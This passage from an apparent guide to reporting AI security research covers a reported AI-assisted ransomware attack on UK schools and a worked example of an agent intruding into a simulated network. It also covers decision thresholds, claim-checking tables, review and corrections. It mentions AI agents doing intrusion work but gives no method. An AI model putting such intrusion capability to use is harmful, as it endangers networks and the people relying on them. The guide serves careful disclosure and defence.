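The security company Bitdefender says criminals used AI in a ransomware attack on UK schools in September 2026, and calls it the first case of its kind. The attack came after the mistakes of 2025, which might have led readers to dismiss AI-powered ransomware as hype. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026) reports that a person appears to have chosen the objectives while an AI agent did much of the repetitive work. The attacker rewrote one failed command in 47 seconds, which Bitdefender thought was too fast for someone typing by hand. The evidence is indirect, but Bitdefender published enough of it for other experts to judge.

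Vague wording can also hide a real danger. Compare these two summaries of the worked example:

> Our preliminary results may suggest that such systems could potentially pose some risk in certain settings.

> The agent broke into our simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts. We do not know whether it could break into a defended one.

The first is so cautious that a defender learns nothing from it. The second is more useful because it states the result plainly and names the most important doubt, instead of putting "may" in every sentence.

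Waiting for certainty has costs too. While researchers collect more data, defenders may not know that they need to prepare.

How sure a finder needs to be depends on what they are asking others to do. Suppose an action costs C and would prevent harm H if the threat is real. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the action is worth taking when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose the threat, if real, would cause £1 million of harm. A £5,000 search of the developer's records that would prevent the harm is worth doing if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the threat is real. Suspending the model at a cost of £600,000 is worth doing only if that chance is above 60%. These figures are invented and real ones are hard to estimate, but they show why one early result can justify a search without justifying a suspension. If the possible harm is enormous, even a small probability can justify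 an expensive action. The report should then make clear that the argument depends on the size of the harm and that the evidence is still weak.

### Checking the conclusions before publication

Before publishing, a finder can list every conclusion in the report, including the title, and write the supporting evidence beside it. The worked example's table might look like this:

| Conclusion | Evidence | What would change it | Who checks it |
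|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can complete this simulated intrusion | Four verified runs | The agent used an answer left in the test files | AISI |
| It succeeds in about a fifth of runs | 4 of 20, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42% | The team left some runs out of the count | AISI |
| The agent does better than a script with the same tools | 4 of 20 against 0 of 20, with a p-value of about 0.11 | A larger experiment | Nobody yet, so the report gives both counts and draws no conclusion |
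| Small companies should monitor their networks | An untested assumption that monitoring would stop the agent | A test in which monitoring fails | A security adviser with nothing to sell |
| The test was not a reportable incident | The laws in force on 30 April 2027 | An amendment, or evidence that the test caused harm | A lawyer |

The table would have exposed the problem with the 80% claim, because the authors would have had to write "attacks by groups said to use AI" beside "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

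At least two outsiders should then read the report. A technical expert who did not work on the experiment should see the withheld material and look for an explanation of the result that doesn't involve the claimed capability. A lawyer should read any sentence about a legal duty or a breach. These reviews don't replace peer review, but they can be finished in days. The report should name the reviewers if they agree, and say what each one checked, so that readers don't assume either of them approved the whole report.

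The press summary comes last. Each sentence in it should match a row of the table, and neither the summary nor its headline should make a stronger claim than the paper. The team can test this by giving only the summary to someone outside the field and asking them to write down what the team showed. If they write that AI can break into company networks, the team should revise the summary.

### Correcting a published report

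Every version of the report should have a date and a version number, and old versions should stay available with a notice that links to the latest one. If a page disappears, people who relied on it can't find out what was wrong. ESET's update is a better example than MIT Sloan's note because it was dated, appeared above the original text and explained what had happened.

Suppose that three weeks after publication the team in the worked example discovers that one of its successful runs was not genuine. The correction might read:

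> **Correction, 21 May 2027 (version 2).** In one of the four successful runs, the agent used a password that we had left in a file by mistake. We now count that run as a failure. The agent completed the intrusion in 3 of 20 runs (15%; 95% interval 5% to 36%), not 4. We still conclude that it can complete this intrusion. Version 1 is below.

The team should also correct the press summary and send the notice to everyone who received the original, starting with the developer, AISI and NCSC. It should also send the notice to journalists who covered the result and ask them to update their articles. Some won't, so the team should put the correction on the page that people are most likely to find when they search for the original claim.
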